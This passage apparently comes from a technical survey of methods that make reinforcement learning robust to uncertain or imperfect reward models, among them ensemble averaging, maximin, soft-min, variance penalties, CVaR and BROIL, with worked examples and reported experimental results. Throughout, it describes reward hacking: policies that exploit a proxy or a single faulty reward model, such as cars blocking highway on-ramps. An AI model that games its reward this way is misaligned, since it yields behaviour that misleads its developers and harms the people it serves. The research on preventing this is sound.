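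The methods differed more when Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model fitted fewer of the wrong labels and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the models' scores makes the feature's influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p², because the feature is scaled by p in each layer. A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts about 20 times as much as one that 20% learn, compared with 4.5 times under score averaging. Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks of individual runs, but a misleading feature that every run learns keeps its full influence.

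In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model. The judge was an AI labeller of the same kind that had labelled the training data, so the result doesn't show whether people would agree. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization longer than averaging six but did not raise peak performance, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. Weight averaging also did better than averaging the models' scores when each method used two models. Ramé and colleagues did not average the scores of more than two, to save computation, so how weight averaging compares with larger ensembles remains open.

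A weight-averaged model gives one score per response and no measure of disagreement. A developer who wants the minimum or variance of the models' scores has to keep the separate models.

### When one large error survives the average

Coste and colleagues point out that averaging does not stop a policy from exploiting a single faulty model. Suppose four models correctly score a bad response at 0 and a fifth scores it at 30. The bad response's mean score is 6, so it beats a good response that all five models score at 5. With k models, an overestimate of size e by one model adds e/k to the mean.

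Adding models can even make matters worse when large errors are rare. Suppose each model independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overrating any bad response by 30 points, and best-of-n draws 1,000 bad responses along with a few good ones worth 5. At least one such error occurs in 63% of batches with one model and in 99.3% with five. With five models, a single error still adds 6 points to the average, which is enough for the bad response to win. The average becomes safer only with seven or more models, because one error then adds less than 5 points. The earlier calculation was more favourable because bell-curve errors are almost never that large.

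The mistake here is using the plain average to estimate quality. Maximizing expected reward can still be right. If errors of this size are rare and independent, four models are very unlikely to have underrated the same response by 30 points, so a Bayesian who knew this would conclude that the fifth had overrated it and put the posterior mean close to 0. But developers seldom know how often their reward models make such errors, and five scores for one response provide little evidence of this. Taking the lowest score rejects the bad response without requiring that knowledge.

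## Maximizing the worst-case reward

Maximin ranks policies by their lowest expected reward across the set. Suppose again that each of five reward models independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of badly overrating a bad response. The lowest of the five scores is then too high only if all five models make the mistake, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance. But a good response scores too low if even one model badly underrates it. If that mistake is equally rare, it affects about 0.5% of good responses.

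### A game between a policy and an adversary

Maximin can be pictured as a game. The developer chooses a policy, and a hypothetical adversary who knows the policy then chooses the reward function in the set that gives it the lowest expected reward. Planning against this adversary produces a policy whose expected reward cannot fall below a known level, provided that the true reward function is in the set.

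In the running example, the adversary picks r₃ against both A and B, which then earn 0 and 3. C earns 4 under every reward function, so the developer chooses C. Mixing responses does not help, because any mixture that includes A or B earns less than 4 under r₃. Maximin over all three functions therefore gives the same policy as training on r₃ alone.

Something similar holds in general. Grand-Clément proves that the order of moves makes no difference if the set is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members:

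max over π of min over r of J(π, r) = min over r of max over π of J(π, r)

A maximin policy is then also optimal for a single reward function, the one the adversary would choose if it had to move first. A finite list of reward functions becomes convex once the developer adds all weighted averages of its members. Adding them doesn't change any policy's worst-case expected reward, because expected reward is linear in the reward function and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Maximin over a list therefore maximizes a weighted mean, but the adversary chooses the weights, so they aren't probabilities based on evidence. In the example, the adversary puts all the weight on r₃.

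### Solving the game for a finite list

In a small, known environment, a developer can find the maximin policy by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the occupancy measure μ(s, a) and a number t:

maximize t, subject to

- t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every reward function rᵢ
- Σₐ μ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ μ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s
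- μ(s, a) ≥ 0

The first constraint keeps t at or below the return under each reward function, so maximizing t maximizes the lowest return. The second makes the visits to each state match the arrivals there, whether from starting in that state or from moving there after an action. Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s from s′ after action a′, and γ is the discount factor. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σₐ μ(s, a).

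This policy is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. A policy with memory would do no better, because it has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, and the return depends only on the occupancy measure.

Randomizing can raise the worst-case reward, though. Suppose there is one state with two actions, X and Y. The first reward function gives 1 for X and 0 for Y, and the second gives the reverse. Always choosing the same action earns 0 under one of the functions. Choosing X with probability p guarantees an expected reward of the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is one half. The adversary's best weights are also one half each, and every policy earns 0.5 under that weighted mean. A developer who knew these weights and trained on the weighted mean could therefore still end up with a policy that always chooses X, whose worst-case reward is 0.

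The policy needs only limited randomization, because a linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. With k reward functions, a policy at a corner uses one action in each visited state plus at most k − 1 extra actions in total. With two reward functions, it therefore needs to randomize in at most one state.

Grand-Clément points out that a policy can do better than the even mixture if it observes its reward after each step. Trying X or Y once is enough to identify the true function, and the policy can choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this gives a total reward of 9.5, against 5 for the even mixture. The advantage disappears if the adversary can also choose the average of the two functions, because both actions then give a reward of ½ and observing it doesn't help the policy choose.

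A language model has too many possible responses for a linear program. Developers instead use a batch of responses to estimate the policy's expected reward under each function, then adjust the policy to raise the lowest estimate. Chakraborty and colleagues train this way when each function represents the preferences of a different group of people.

### The minimum for each response and the minimum for the policy

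Much work on language models does something different. Like Coste and colleagues, it trains the policy on the lowest score for each response, a rule that Hahami and colleagues list as worst-case optimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to the scores implied by an ensemble of trained policies. The average of these minima can never exceed the policy's true worst case:

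E[ minᵢ rᵢ(x, y) ] ≤ minᵢ E[ rᵢ(x, y) ]

Responses X and Y show how large the gap can be. Each has a minimum reward of 0, so a policy trained on per-response minima scores 0 whichever it chooses and gets no learning signal. An even mixture of the two earns 0.5 on average under both reward functions. If a third response scores 0.1 under both, the policy learns to choose it every time, even though the mixture would earn more under either function.

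The per-response rule lets the adversary switch reward functions after seeing each response. In a task with many steps, taking the minimum at each step lets it switch every time. Suppose a task has ten steps, and r₁ gives 1 for each odd step and 0 for each even step, while r₂ does the reverse. Both functions give a total of 5, but the per-step minima add up to 0. Taking these minima judges the policy against all 1,024 combinations of the two functions across the ten steps, but only two of those combinations are in the developer's set.

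Operations researchers call a set rectangular if the adversary's options in one state don't depend on its choices in other states. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) explain that this assumption keeps the calculations manageable but can make policies too cautious. They limit the total distance between the adversary's reward function and a nominal one, so a large change in one state leaves less room for changes elsewhere. In their experiments, the resulting policies were less cautious.

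Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for their ellipsoid of reward heads. A per-response penalty subtracts the average of the responses' uncertainty margins from the policy's reward, while a per-policy minimum subtracts only the margin of the policy's average embedding. Suppose M is the identity matrix and a policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses with perpendicular embeddings of length one. The per-response penalty is b, while the per-policy penalty is b/10, because no single head in the ellipsoid can have the largest possible error on all 100 responses at once.

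Using one reward function for all prompts also lets a policy hedge across them. The following example adapts one of Grand-Clément's to two prompts. The only sensible response to the first prompt scores 1 under r₁ and 0 under r₂. The second prompt has a safe response, which scores 0 under both functions, and a gamble, which scores −1 under r₁ and 1 under r₂. If the second prompt were the only one, maximin would choose the safe response. If the prompts are equally common, maximin gambles half the time, because the gamble scores well under r₂, the function under which the first prompt's response scores worse. This raises the guaranteed average from 0 to 0.25. A policy that maximized the per-response minimum would never choose the gamble.

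The per-response rule gives each response a single score, so standard training software works unchanged. Its guarantee is valid, though often much too low. The per-policy guarantee covers only the average, so with the even mixture of X and Y, half the users receive a worthless response whichever reward function is true.

### All rewards with a given correlation to a proxy

The adversary can also choose from an infinite set of reward functions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in familiar behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to make autonomous cars block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when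 training on a correlated proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy it started from.

Their remedy is Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty on visits that the reference policy rarely makes. Scale the occupancy measures so that they add up to 1, and let L(s, a) be the trained policy's share of visits to a pair divided by the reference policy's share. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

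χ² = E_ref[ L² ] − 1,

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's visits. ORPO trains on one proxy and derives the penalty from a lower bound on the true reward.

Liu and colleagues, in their paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, solve the maximin problem itself for their set of all rewards with correlation ρ to the proxy, with everything standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The correlation is an average over the reference policy's visits, while the reward to maximize is an average over the trained policy's. A change of measure puts both on the same footing by reweighting with L:

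E_π[ R ] = E_ref[ L R ]

They find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter route leads to the same answer. Let P be the standardized proxy and m its average under the trained policy. Every R in the set has the form ρP + √(1 − ρ²) U, where U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with P. The adversary can choose only U. Now split L into 1 + mP and a remainder, which is the part of the policy's shift in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for. The remainder has standard deviation √(χ² − m²), and the adversary does the most damage by making U point in exactly the opposite direction:

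R*(s, a) = ρP − √(1 − ρ²) (L − 1 − mP) / √(χ² − m²)

The worst reward is thus low wherever the policy goes more often than its proxy score would explain. Substituting it gives the quantity to maximize:

worst case = ρm − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − m²)

The reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set, so a positive worst-case score guarantees an improvement over it, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The guarantee holds only if the policy avoids every state-action pair that the reference policy never visits.

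The running example shows how this works. Let r₁ be the proxy, let the reference policy give A, B and C equally often, and set ρ = 0.8. With only three responses, exactly two standardized rewards have this correlation with the proxy:

| Response | Proxy | First possible reward | Second possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.07 | 0.30 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.27 | 1.05 | −0.62 |
| C | −1.34 | −1.35 | −0.79 |

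Always giving A maximizes the proxy but guarantees a gain of only 0.30. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% guarantees 0.60. This mixture changes each response's probability in proportion to its standardized proxy score, so there is no remainder for the adversary to exploit. Optimizing ORPO's objective would give A about 69% of the time and guarantee 0.53. These guarantees don't apply if the true reward is r₃, which has a correlation of −0.89 with r₁ and so lies outside the set. Under r₃ the 60–40 mixture earns 1.2, about half of the reference policy's 2.3.

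Laidlaw and colleagues had already proved a lower bound on the same improvement:

(1/ρ) [ m − √(1 − ρ²) √χ² ]

Liu and colleagues derive the exact worst case, so their value is at least as high as this bound for every policy. But both are positive for the same policies, those for which m exceeds √(1 − ρ²) √χ². For a policy that has already been trained, the newer formula therefore gives a better estimate of the guaranteed improvement, but it never shows a guaranteed improvement when the older bound doesn't. Its practical benefit must come from leading training to different policies.

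### How the penalty compares with KL

The usual KL penalty is also a form of maximin. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier results of this kind. The adversary may subtract an overestimate u from the proxy score, as long as exp(u/β) averages no more than 1 over the starting model's responses, so u can be large only on responses that model seldom gives. The paper also notes that reward sets often contain many functions that rank all policies identically, and that an adversary searching step by step can waste steps moving among them. Removing the duplicates leaves the worst-case return unchanged.

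The chi-squared penalty penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. KL averages log L over the trained policy's visits, while chi-squared averages L − 1. A response that training has made 1,000 times more likely counts for 6.9 in the first average and 999 in the second. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that KL allows nonsensical text because it grows slowly.

They also found that the penalty should apply to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities when a task has many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in action probabilities left the true reward no better than the reference policy's −72,600, even with the best penalty strength, while a chi-squared penalty on changes in the occupancy measure raised it to −47,600. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt,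 the two kinds of penalty are the same.

### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in five environments, training only on the proxy in each:

- **Traffic:** autonomous cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewards speed where the true reward counts commuting time.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
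- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy measures the patient's expected costs instead of the health risk.
- **Tomato:** a robot waters plants on a grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- **RLHF:** a language model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on a 70-million-parameter reward model, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the true reward.

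The table gives true rewards in each environment's own units and worst-case rewards in standard deviations.

| Environment | Reference, true | ORPO, true | Maximin, true | ORPO, worst case | Maximin, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
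| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximin had a better worst-case reward than ORPO in all five environments. It also earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five, while ORPO earned less than the reference policy in Pandemic. ORPO earned more true reward than Maximin in Traffic, Tomato and RLHF, but the comparison may favor ORPO because its procedure chooses the penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

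More seriously, the worst-case columns show negative values for all five trained policies, even though the figures leave out trajectories that go where the reference policy never went. The reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set, so an optimal maximin policy cannot have a negative worst case. By the method's own criterion, the developer should have kept the reference policy. Training evidently fell well short of the maximin solution, and the theorem does not guarantee the higher true rewards found in the experiments.

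Part of the difficulty is estimating L, which Liu and colleagues do with a separate network in the more complex control tasks. When they trained this network more thoroughly within ORPO, the worst case improved in all four environments they tested, and in Tomato it reached −1.09, better than maximin's −1.37. The results also depended heavily on ρ. In Traffic, only two of the nine values they tried gave more true reward than the reference policy. At ρ = 0.1, the policy should in theory stay close to the reference, but the true reward fell to −1,428.

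### The case for maximin

Maximin's guarantee holds as long as the true reward function is in the set, however unlikely that function seemed. This is useful when the errors come from unfamiliar responses, because the data provide little evidence of how probable such errors are.

Pessimism also changes which uncertainties matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) studies a version of best-of-n that picks the response with the highest lower bound on its reward. Suppose each estimate is within w(y) of the truth, so that the lower bound is the estimate minus w(y). Write ŷ for the response chosen and y* for the best one available. Then:

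reward(ŷ) ≥ lower bound(ŷ) ≥ lower bound(y*) ≥ reward(y*) − 2w(y*)

The maximum loss from the pessimistic choice depends only on how well the developer knows the value of the best response. Ordinary best-of-n can lose as much as w(y*) + w(ŷ), and choosing the highest estimate tends to select responses with a large w(ŷ). If the best response has a margin of 0.5 and an unfamiliar one has a margin of 10, the pessimistic choice loses at most 1, while the ordinary choice can lose 10.5. For the pessimistic choice, the data therefore have to cover only good responses well.

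The adversary's choice can also help a developer find flaws in the proxy. When Liu and colleagues searched for the worst weighted sum of features for ORPO's policy in Pandemic, they found one with a large weight on political cost, which the proxy had left out. Political cost was already on the list of features, so the search could show that omitting it from the proxy mattered, but it could not have found a feature missing from the list.

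### The case against maximin

A single implausible function can determine which policy maximin selects. If r₃ has a probability of 1% and r₁ and r₂ are equally likely, A has an expected reward of 9.4 and C has 4, but maximin still selects C. If the developer removes r₃ from the set, maximin selects A. Excluding unlikely functions requires a plausibility cutoff, so a small change in the evidence about r₃ can move it across the cutoff and switch the policy between A and C. Other rules avoid this jump by limiting how much weight a single function can receive.

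With a trained ensemble, the degree of caution also depends on how many models the developer trained. If the models' errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of 5 scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is 2.0 below. Adding models gives the developer more information but makes the policy more pessimistic. An arbitrary offset in one model's scores can have an even larger effect.

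Maximin can also leave the reference policy unchanged if the set is so wide that some function in it penalizes every departure from that policy. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can prevent training from finding a good direction. The correlation set partly avoids this problem. When a policy gives one response to each prompt and the proxy scores are bounded, it can always shift probability slightly in proportion to the standardized proxy score, which guarantees a small improvement for any ρ above 0. In tasks with many steps, the environment may not allow such a shift.

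The set can also include implausible reward functions. ORPO's worst-case reward in Pandemic is more than five million standard deviations below the reference policy's. Only a reward function with enormous penalties on situations that the reference policy almost never reaches could produce such a number, and no designer would consider it plausible. Liu and colleagues address this with their narrower set of weighted sums of known features. Policies trained against this set had worst-case rewards within it of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, and they earned more true reward than policies trained against the full set. When the adversary could use the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Narrowing the set made the policies less cautious, but it also excluded an error that the developer needed to guard against, the omission of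 true-reward features from the proxy.

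## Soft-min, variance penalties and tail averages

Maximin lets the adversary put all the weight on one reward function, however improbable, while the mean rule keeps the weights fixed. Soft-min and conditional value at risk (CVaR) lie between the two. Soft-min penalizes the adversary for shifting weight towards unfavourable functions, and CVaR limits how much weight any function can receive. A variance penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score, approximates soft-min.

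### An adversary who pays to change the weights

Let pᵢ be the probability of the i-th reward function and rᵢ the score it gives to a response. In the derivation by Hahami and colleagues, the adversary replaces the probabilities pᵢ with new ones, qᵢ, chosen to minimize

Σ qᵢ rᵢ + τ KL(q, p), with KL(q, p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first term is the expected score under the new probabilities. The second is the price of moving away from the old ones, and the temperature τ sets its level. Hahami and colleagues find the minimum with a Lagrange multiplier, but rearranging the expression also works. Define

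Z = Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ) and qᵢ* = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Z.

Substituting these gives

Σ qᵢ rᵢ + τ KL(q, p) = −τ log Z + τ KL(q, q*).

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when its two arguments match, so the adversary chooses q*. What remains is the soft-min:

soft-min = −τ log Σ pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)

For response A in the running example, with three equally likely functions and τ = 2, the adversary puts 98% of the weight on r₃. This lowers the expected score from 6.33 to 0.16 and costs 2.00, so the soft-min is 2.16. The choice among the three responses depends on the temperature:

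| τ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.81 | 5.56 | 4 | A |
| 2 | 2.16 | 4.66 | 4 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 3.55 | 4 | C |

The switch from A to B comes at a temperature of about 12.9, and the switch from B to C at about 0.95.

As τ grows, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them close to their original values, so the soft-min approaches the mean. As τ falls towards zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary can move all the weight to the lowest score, so the soft-min approaches the minimum. Moving all the weight to function i adds a penalty of τ log(1/pᵢ), so the soft-min can't exceed rᵢ + τ log(1/pᵢ) for any i. With k equally likely functions, it is therefore at most τ log k above the lowest score.

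The same penalty limits the influence of improbable reward functions. If r₃ has a probability of 1% and r₁ and r₂ are equally likely, A has a soft-min of 7.94 at τ = 2, compared with 6.65 for B, while maximin would still choose C. A's score falls smoothly as r₃ becomes more likely, and B overtakes it when r₃'s probability passes about 3%. The mean rule would not switch until 45%. Soft-min therefore requires the probabilities of the reward functions but no plausibility cutoff.

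Soft-min also has a Bayesian interpretation that involves no adversary. It ranks responses by their expected utility to a risk-averse developer, for whom a reward of r has utility −exp(−r/τ). To this developer, an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth the same as a certain reward of 4.38 at τ = 20 and 1.37 at τ = 2, compared with 5 for a risk-neutral developer.

Hahami and colleagues apply the formula to each response separately. As with the minimum, this is more cautious than applying it to the policy's expected rewards. In the earlier example, one reward function gives 1 to response X and 0 to response Y, and the other does the reverse. At τ = 1, each response has a soft-min of 0.38, while applying the formula to the expected rewards of an even mixture gives 0.5.

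### The temperature and the KL coefficient

The temperature τ is separate from β, the strength of the KL penalty on the policy. Both multiply a KL divergence, but τ's compares probabilities of reward functions, while β's compares probabilities of responses. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but note that they can differ.

As before, optimizing a single reward function rᵢ multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(rᵢ/β), up to rescaling. Optimizing the mean reward multiplies it by the geometric mean of these multipliers, and optimizing the soft-min with τ = β multiplies it by their harmonic mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule, β log Σ pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β), which corresponds to the arithmetic mean and raises the scores of uncertain responses. Their derivation treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, an assumption that maximizing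 expected reward does not require.

But tying τ to the KL coefficient can make the rule extremely cautious. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs. With τ also at 0.01, the soft-min of five scores is within 0.02 of the lowest, so it is practically the minimum. A developer who weakened the KL penalty to let the policy move further would also make the reward more pessimistic, perhaps unintentionally, unless they tuned τ separately.

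### When a variance penalty is a good approximation

Expanding the soft-min in powers of 1/τ gives

soft-min = mean − variance/(2τ) + κ₃/(6τ²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Keeping only the first two terms produces the rule that Coste and colleagues call uncertainty-weighted optimization:

mean − λ × variance, with λ = 1/(2τ)

The two rules agree exactly if the plausible scores for a response follow a bell curve, because all the later terms are then zero. A last-layer posterior of the kind described earlier gives each response such a curve. For other distributions, the approximation is good when the scores vary little relative to τ. At τ = 20, it gives A 5.83, close to the exact 5.81.

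The variance penalty approximates soft-min badly at λ = 0.5 (τ = 1), the value that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n. A's scores of 10, 9 and 0 have a mean of 6.33 and a variance of 20.2, so the penalized score is −3.78. No weighted average of the three scores could be that low, since the lowest is 0. The exact soft-min is 1.10, and adding the next term of the expansion increases the error by lowering the result to −14.1. The approximation also changes the choice, because the variance penalty favours C with 4 over B with 3.56, while soft-min narrowly favours B with 4.04.

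The penalized score can fall below the minimum because variance counts unusually high scores as well as low ones. In finance, *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) points out that ranking investments by mean and variance does not always favour more money over less. The same happens with reward models. Raising A's highest score from 10 to 11 lowers its penalized score from −3.78 to −4.78. Once a member's score exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), raising it further lowers the penalized score. A response that scored 0 under all three functions would also beat A, even though A scores at least 0 under each.

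The portfolio paper's remedy is to set aside part of the payoff whenever that improves the combination of mean and variance. For A, this lowers the scores of 10 and 9 to 3, which gives a penalized score of 1. The corrected score can never fall below the minimum, because the rule can always remove the variance by lowering every score to the minimum.

### What the measured variance contains

The formula assumes that variance reflects uncertainty about quality, but arbitrary constants in the scores also contribute. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) measured both sources of variation in ten reward models trained in the same way. Scores ran from 1 to 20. The median variance across models in the preferred response's score was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the type of prompt. The median variance in the difference between the preferred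 and rejected responses' scores, which cancels any constant, was between 0.01 and 1.4. On reasoning prompts, this difference hardly varied across models, even though the scores themselves varied widely.

Such constants can reverse the penalty's effect. Adding 10 to r₃ in the running example gives A scores of 10, 9 and 10, so A now looks like the response the functions agree on most. With λ = 0.5, A's penalized score rises to 9.56, while C, on which the functions originally agreed exactly, falls to −3.78. The developer therefore has to remove the constants before measuring variance.

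Small ensembles add estimation error. With five members, the variance estimate has the 71% relative error mentioned earlier. If the true variance is 4 and λ = 0.5, the penalty should be 2, but the estimated penalty is often anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4. If the scores are normally distributed, about 9% of responses have an estimated variance less than a quarter of the true one. Optimization makes this problem more serious, because a search over thousands of responses will favour those whose variance the ensemble underestimated.

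The choice of variance formula also matters when the ensemble has few members. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by k, while Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1. Dividing by k − 1 makes the variance estimate unbiased and, with five members, 25% larger. In the three-function example, it lowers A's penalized score from −3.78 to −8.83.

Computing the soft-min directly from the scores avoids estimating a variance, but with few scores the result is too high on average, which makes the rule less cautious than intended. Suppose the plausible scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 and τ = 0.5. The true soft-min is 9 below the mean. The lowest of five scores is on average only 3.5 below the mean, and a soft-min computed from those five can't be lower than the lowest of them. At low temperatures, the result also depends almost entirely on a single low score.

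Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles, since the later terms of the expansion are even harder to estimate. But in their own illustration, where eight of ten models give a suspect response a high score and two give it a low one, the variance form falls below all ten scores at low temperatures. The recommendation is reasonable when the temperature τ is large compared with the spread of the scores. At lower temperatures, the direct formula at least stays within the range of the scores.

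### Dividing by the variance instead

Subtracting the variance pushes a policy away from uncertain responses, even though uncertainty alone does not make a response bad. Banerjee and colleagues study a different goal: minimizing the probability that the trained policy does no better than the starting one. They assume that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus bell-curve noise. For small changes to the policy, and with independent errors, the safest update changes each response's probability in proportion to

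(R(x, y) − c) / σ²(x, y),

where R is the estimated reward, σ² its variance and c a weighted average of the rewards for that prompt. A very uncertain response therefore keeps roughly its original probability. Under a variance penalty, its probability would fall towards zero.

In simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the starting policy, policies updated by the formula failed to improve on the starting policy in 5 to 7% of cases. The failure rate was 16 to 19% for updates that ignored the variance. Subtracting a tenth of the variance made little difference, and subtracting all of it raised the failure rate to between 20 and 33%.

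The result concerns only how often training fails, so a slight decline counts the same as a disaster. The proof also covers only policy changes small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. When the permitted change was 200 times larger than that limit, the variance-based update was the riskier one in one of 20 simulated problems. Because the noise averages zero for every response, the model excludes consistent overestimates of unfamiliar responses, which a penalty could help to avoid.

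### Averaging over the worst cases

CVaR averages over the worst fraction δ of cases. It equals the mean when δ = 1 and the minimum when δ is no larger than the probability of the worst function. Equivalently, an adversary can change the weights without penalty but can't raise the weight of function i above pᵢ/δ.

In the example at δ = 0.6, the worst 60% consists of the lowest score, which has probability one third, and part of the middle score. Their weighted average is 4 for A, 4.33 for B and 4 for C. If the policy must choose a single response, CVaR selects A when δ is above two thirds, B when it is between one half and two thirds, and C when it is below one half.

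Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to calculate and optimize this average together. Applied to rewards, their method gives

CVaR = max over t of: t − (1/δ) Σ pᵢ max(0, t − Jᵢ(π)).

The number t acts as a target, and the formula subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by δ. The best target is the value at risk, the reward at the edge of the worst fraction. For A at δ = 0.6, the best target is 9. A falls short only under r₃, by 9, so the result is 9 − 9/(3 × 0.6) = 4. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to distributions such as a finite list of scenarios, which is what a sampled reward set provides.

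Value at risk is a less attractive objective than CVaR because it doesn't depend on how bad the cases below it are, and maximizing it is computationally intractable in general. CVaR includes those cases and can be maximized with a linear program.

Much work in reinforcement learning uses CVaR for a different kind of risk, which comes from chance events when the reward function is known. In *Return Capping* (2025), for instance, CVaR is the average return of the worst trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a policy goes through. Protecting against one kind of risk doesn't by itself protect against the other. The even mixture of X and Y has a CVaR of 0.5 over the two reward functions for every δ, but its CVaR over the worst half of responses is 0 under either function. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes CVaR over a posterior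 that can include uncertainty about both the reward and how the environment changes.

### Mixing the mean with the tail

CVaR alone can produce overly cautious behaviour, because it gives no credit for improvements outside the tail. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with expected return:

maximize over π: w × mean + (1 − w) × CVaR

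Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, often a posterior learned from demonstrations. At w = 1 it follows the mean rule and at w = 0 it maximizes CVaR. For N sampled reward functions in a small, known environment, the optimal policy is the solution of a linear program. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the target t and a shortfall zᵢ for each function:

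maximize w Σ pᵢ Jᵢ + (1 − w) [ t − (1/δ) Σ pᵢ zᵢ ], subject to

- Jᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every i
- zᵢ ≥ t − Jᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
- the same conditions on μ as in the maximin program

The general program reduces to the maximin program when w = 0 and δ is smaller than every pᵢ. The penalty for a shortfall then always exceeds the gain from a higher target, so every zᵢ is zero and t can't exceed any Jᵢ. The general program can still be solved with thousands of states. Brown and colleagues solved one for a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to learn the posterior.

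In their first test, factory machines aged through four stages, and at each stage the policy could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but had a small chance of a very high cost, which grew as the machine aged. With 2,000 sampled reward functions, the policy chosen by the mean rule never replaced parts. The policy that maximized CVaR over the worst 1% sometimes replaced them at the second and third stages and always did at the fourth. Intermediate values of w greatly improved the worst cases with a small loss in expected return. However, the worst 1% contains only 20 of the 2,000 functions, so random variation in the sample could affect the most cautious policies.

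In their second test, a robot saw one demonstration of a route across a grid of white and red cells. The demonstration avoided red but did not show how heavily red was penalized. Under the mean rule, the robot took a shortcut through red cells. Even maximizing CVaR over the worst 5% led it across one red cell, because some plausible reward functions also penalized white cells, which made a long detour worse. When Brown and colleagues measured performance relative to the demonstrator instead, the most cautious policy avoided red completely. Behaviour therefore depends on which outcome counts as zero as well as on the level of caution.

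BROIL had higher returns in the worst cases than two earlier methods, one maximin and one risk-neutral. But Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the same posterior BROIL had optimized over. The comparison therefore confirms that BROIL optimizes its objective well, but doesn't show how it would perform if the posterior were wrong.

### The policy-gradient version

The linear program requires a list of all the states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

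1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the trajectories under every reward function to estimate each Jᵢ.
3. Find the best target t, which must equal one of the Jᵢ, by trying them all.
4. Adjust the policy to raise a weighted sum of the Jᵢ.

In the last step, the weight of function i is w pᵢ if Jᵢ is above the target and [w + (1 − w)/δ] pᵢ otherwise. With w = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, a function in the tail counts six times as much as an equally likely one outside it. Scoring each trajectory many times requires more computation but no more experience in the environment.

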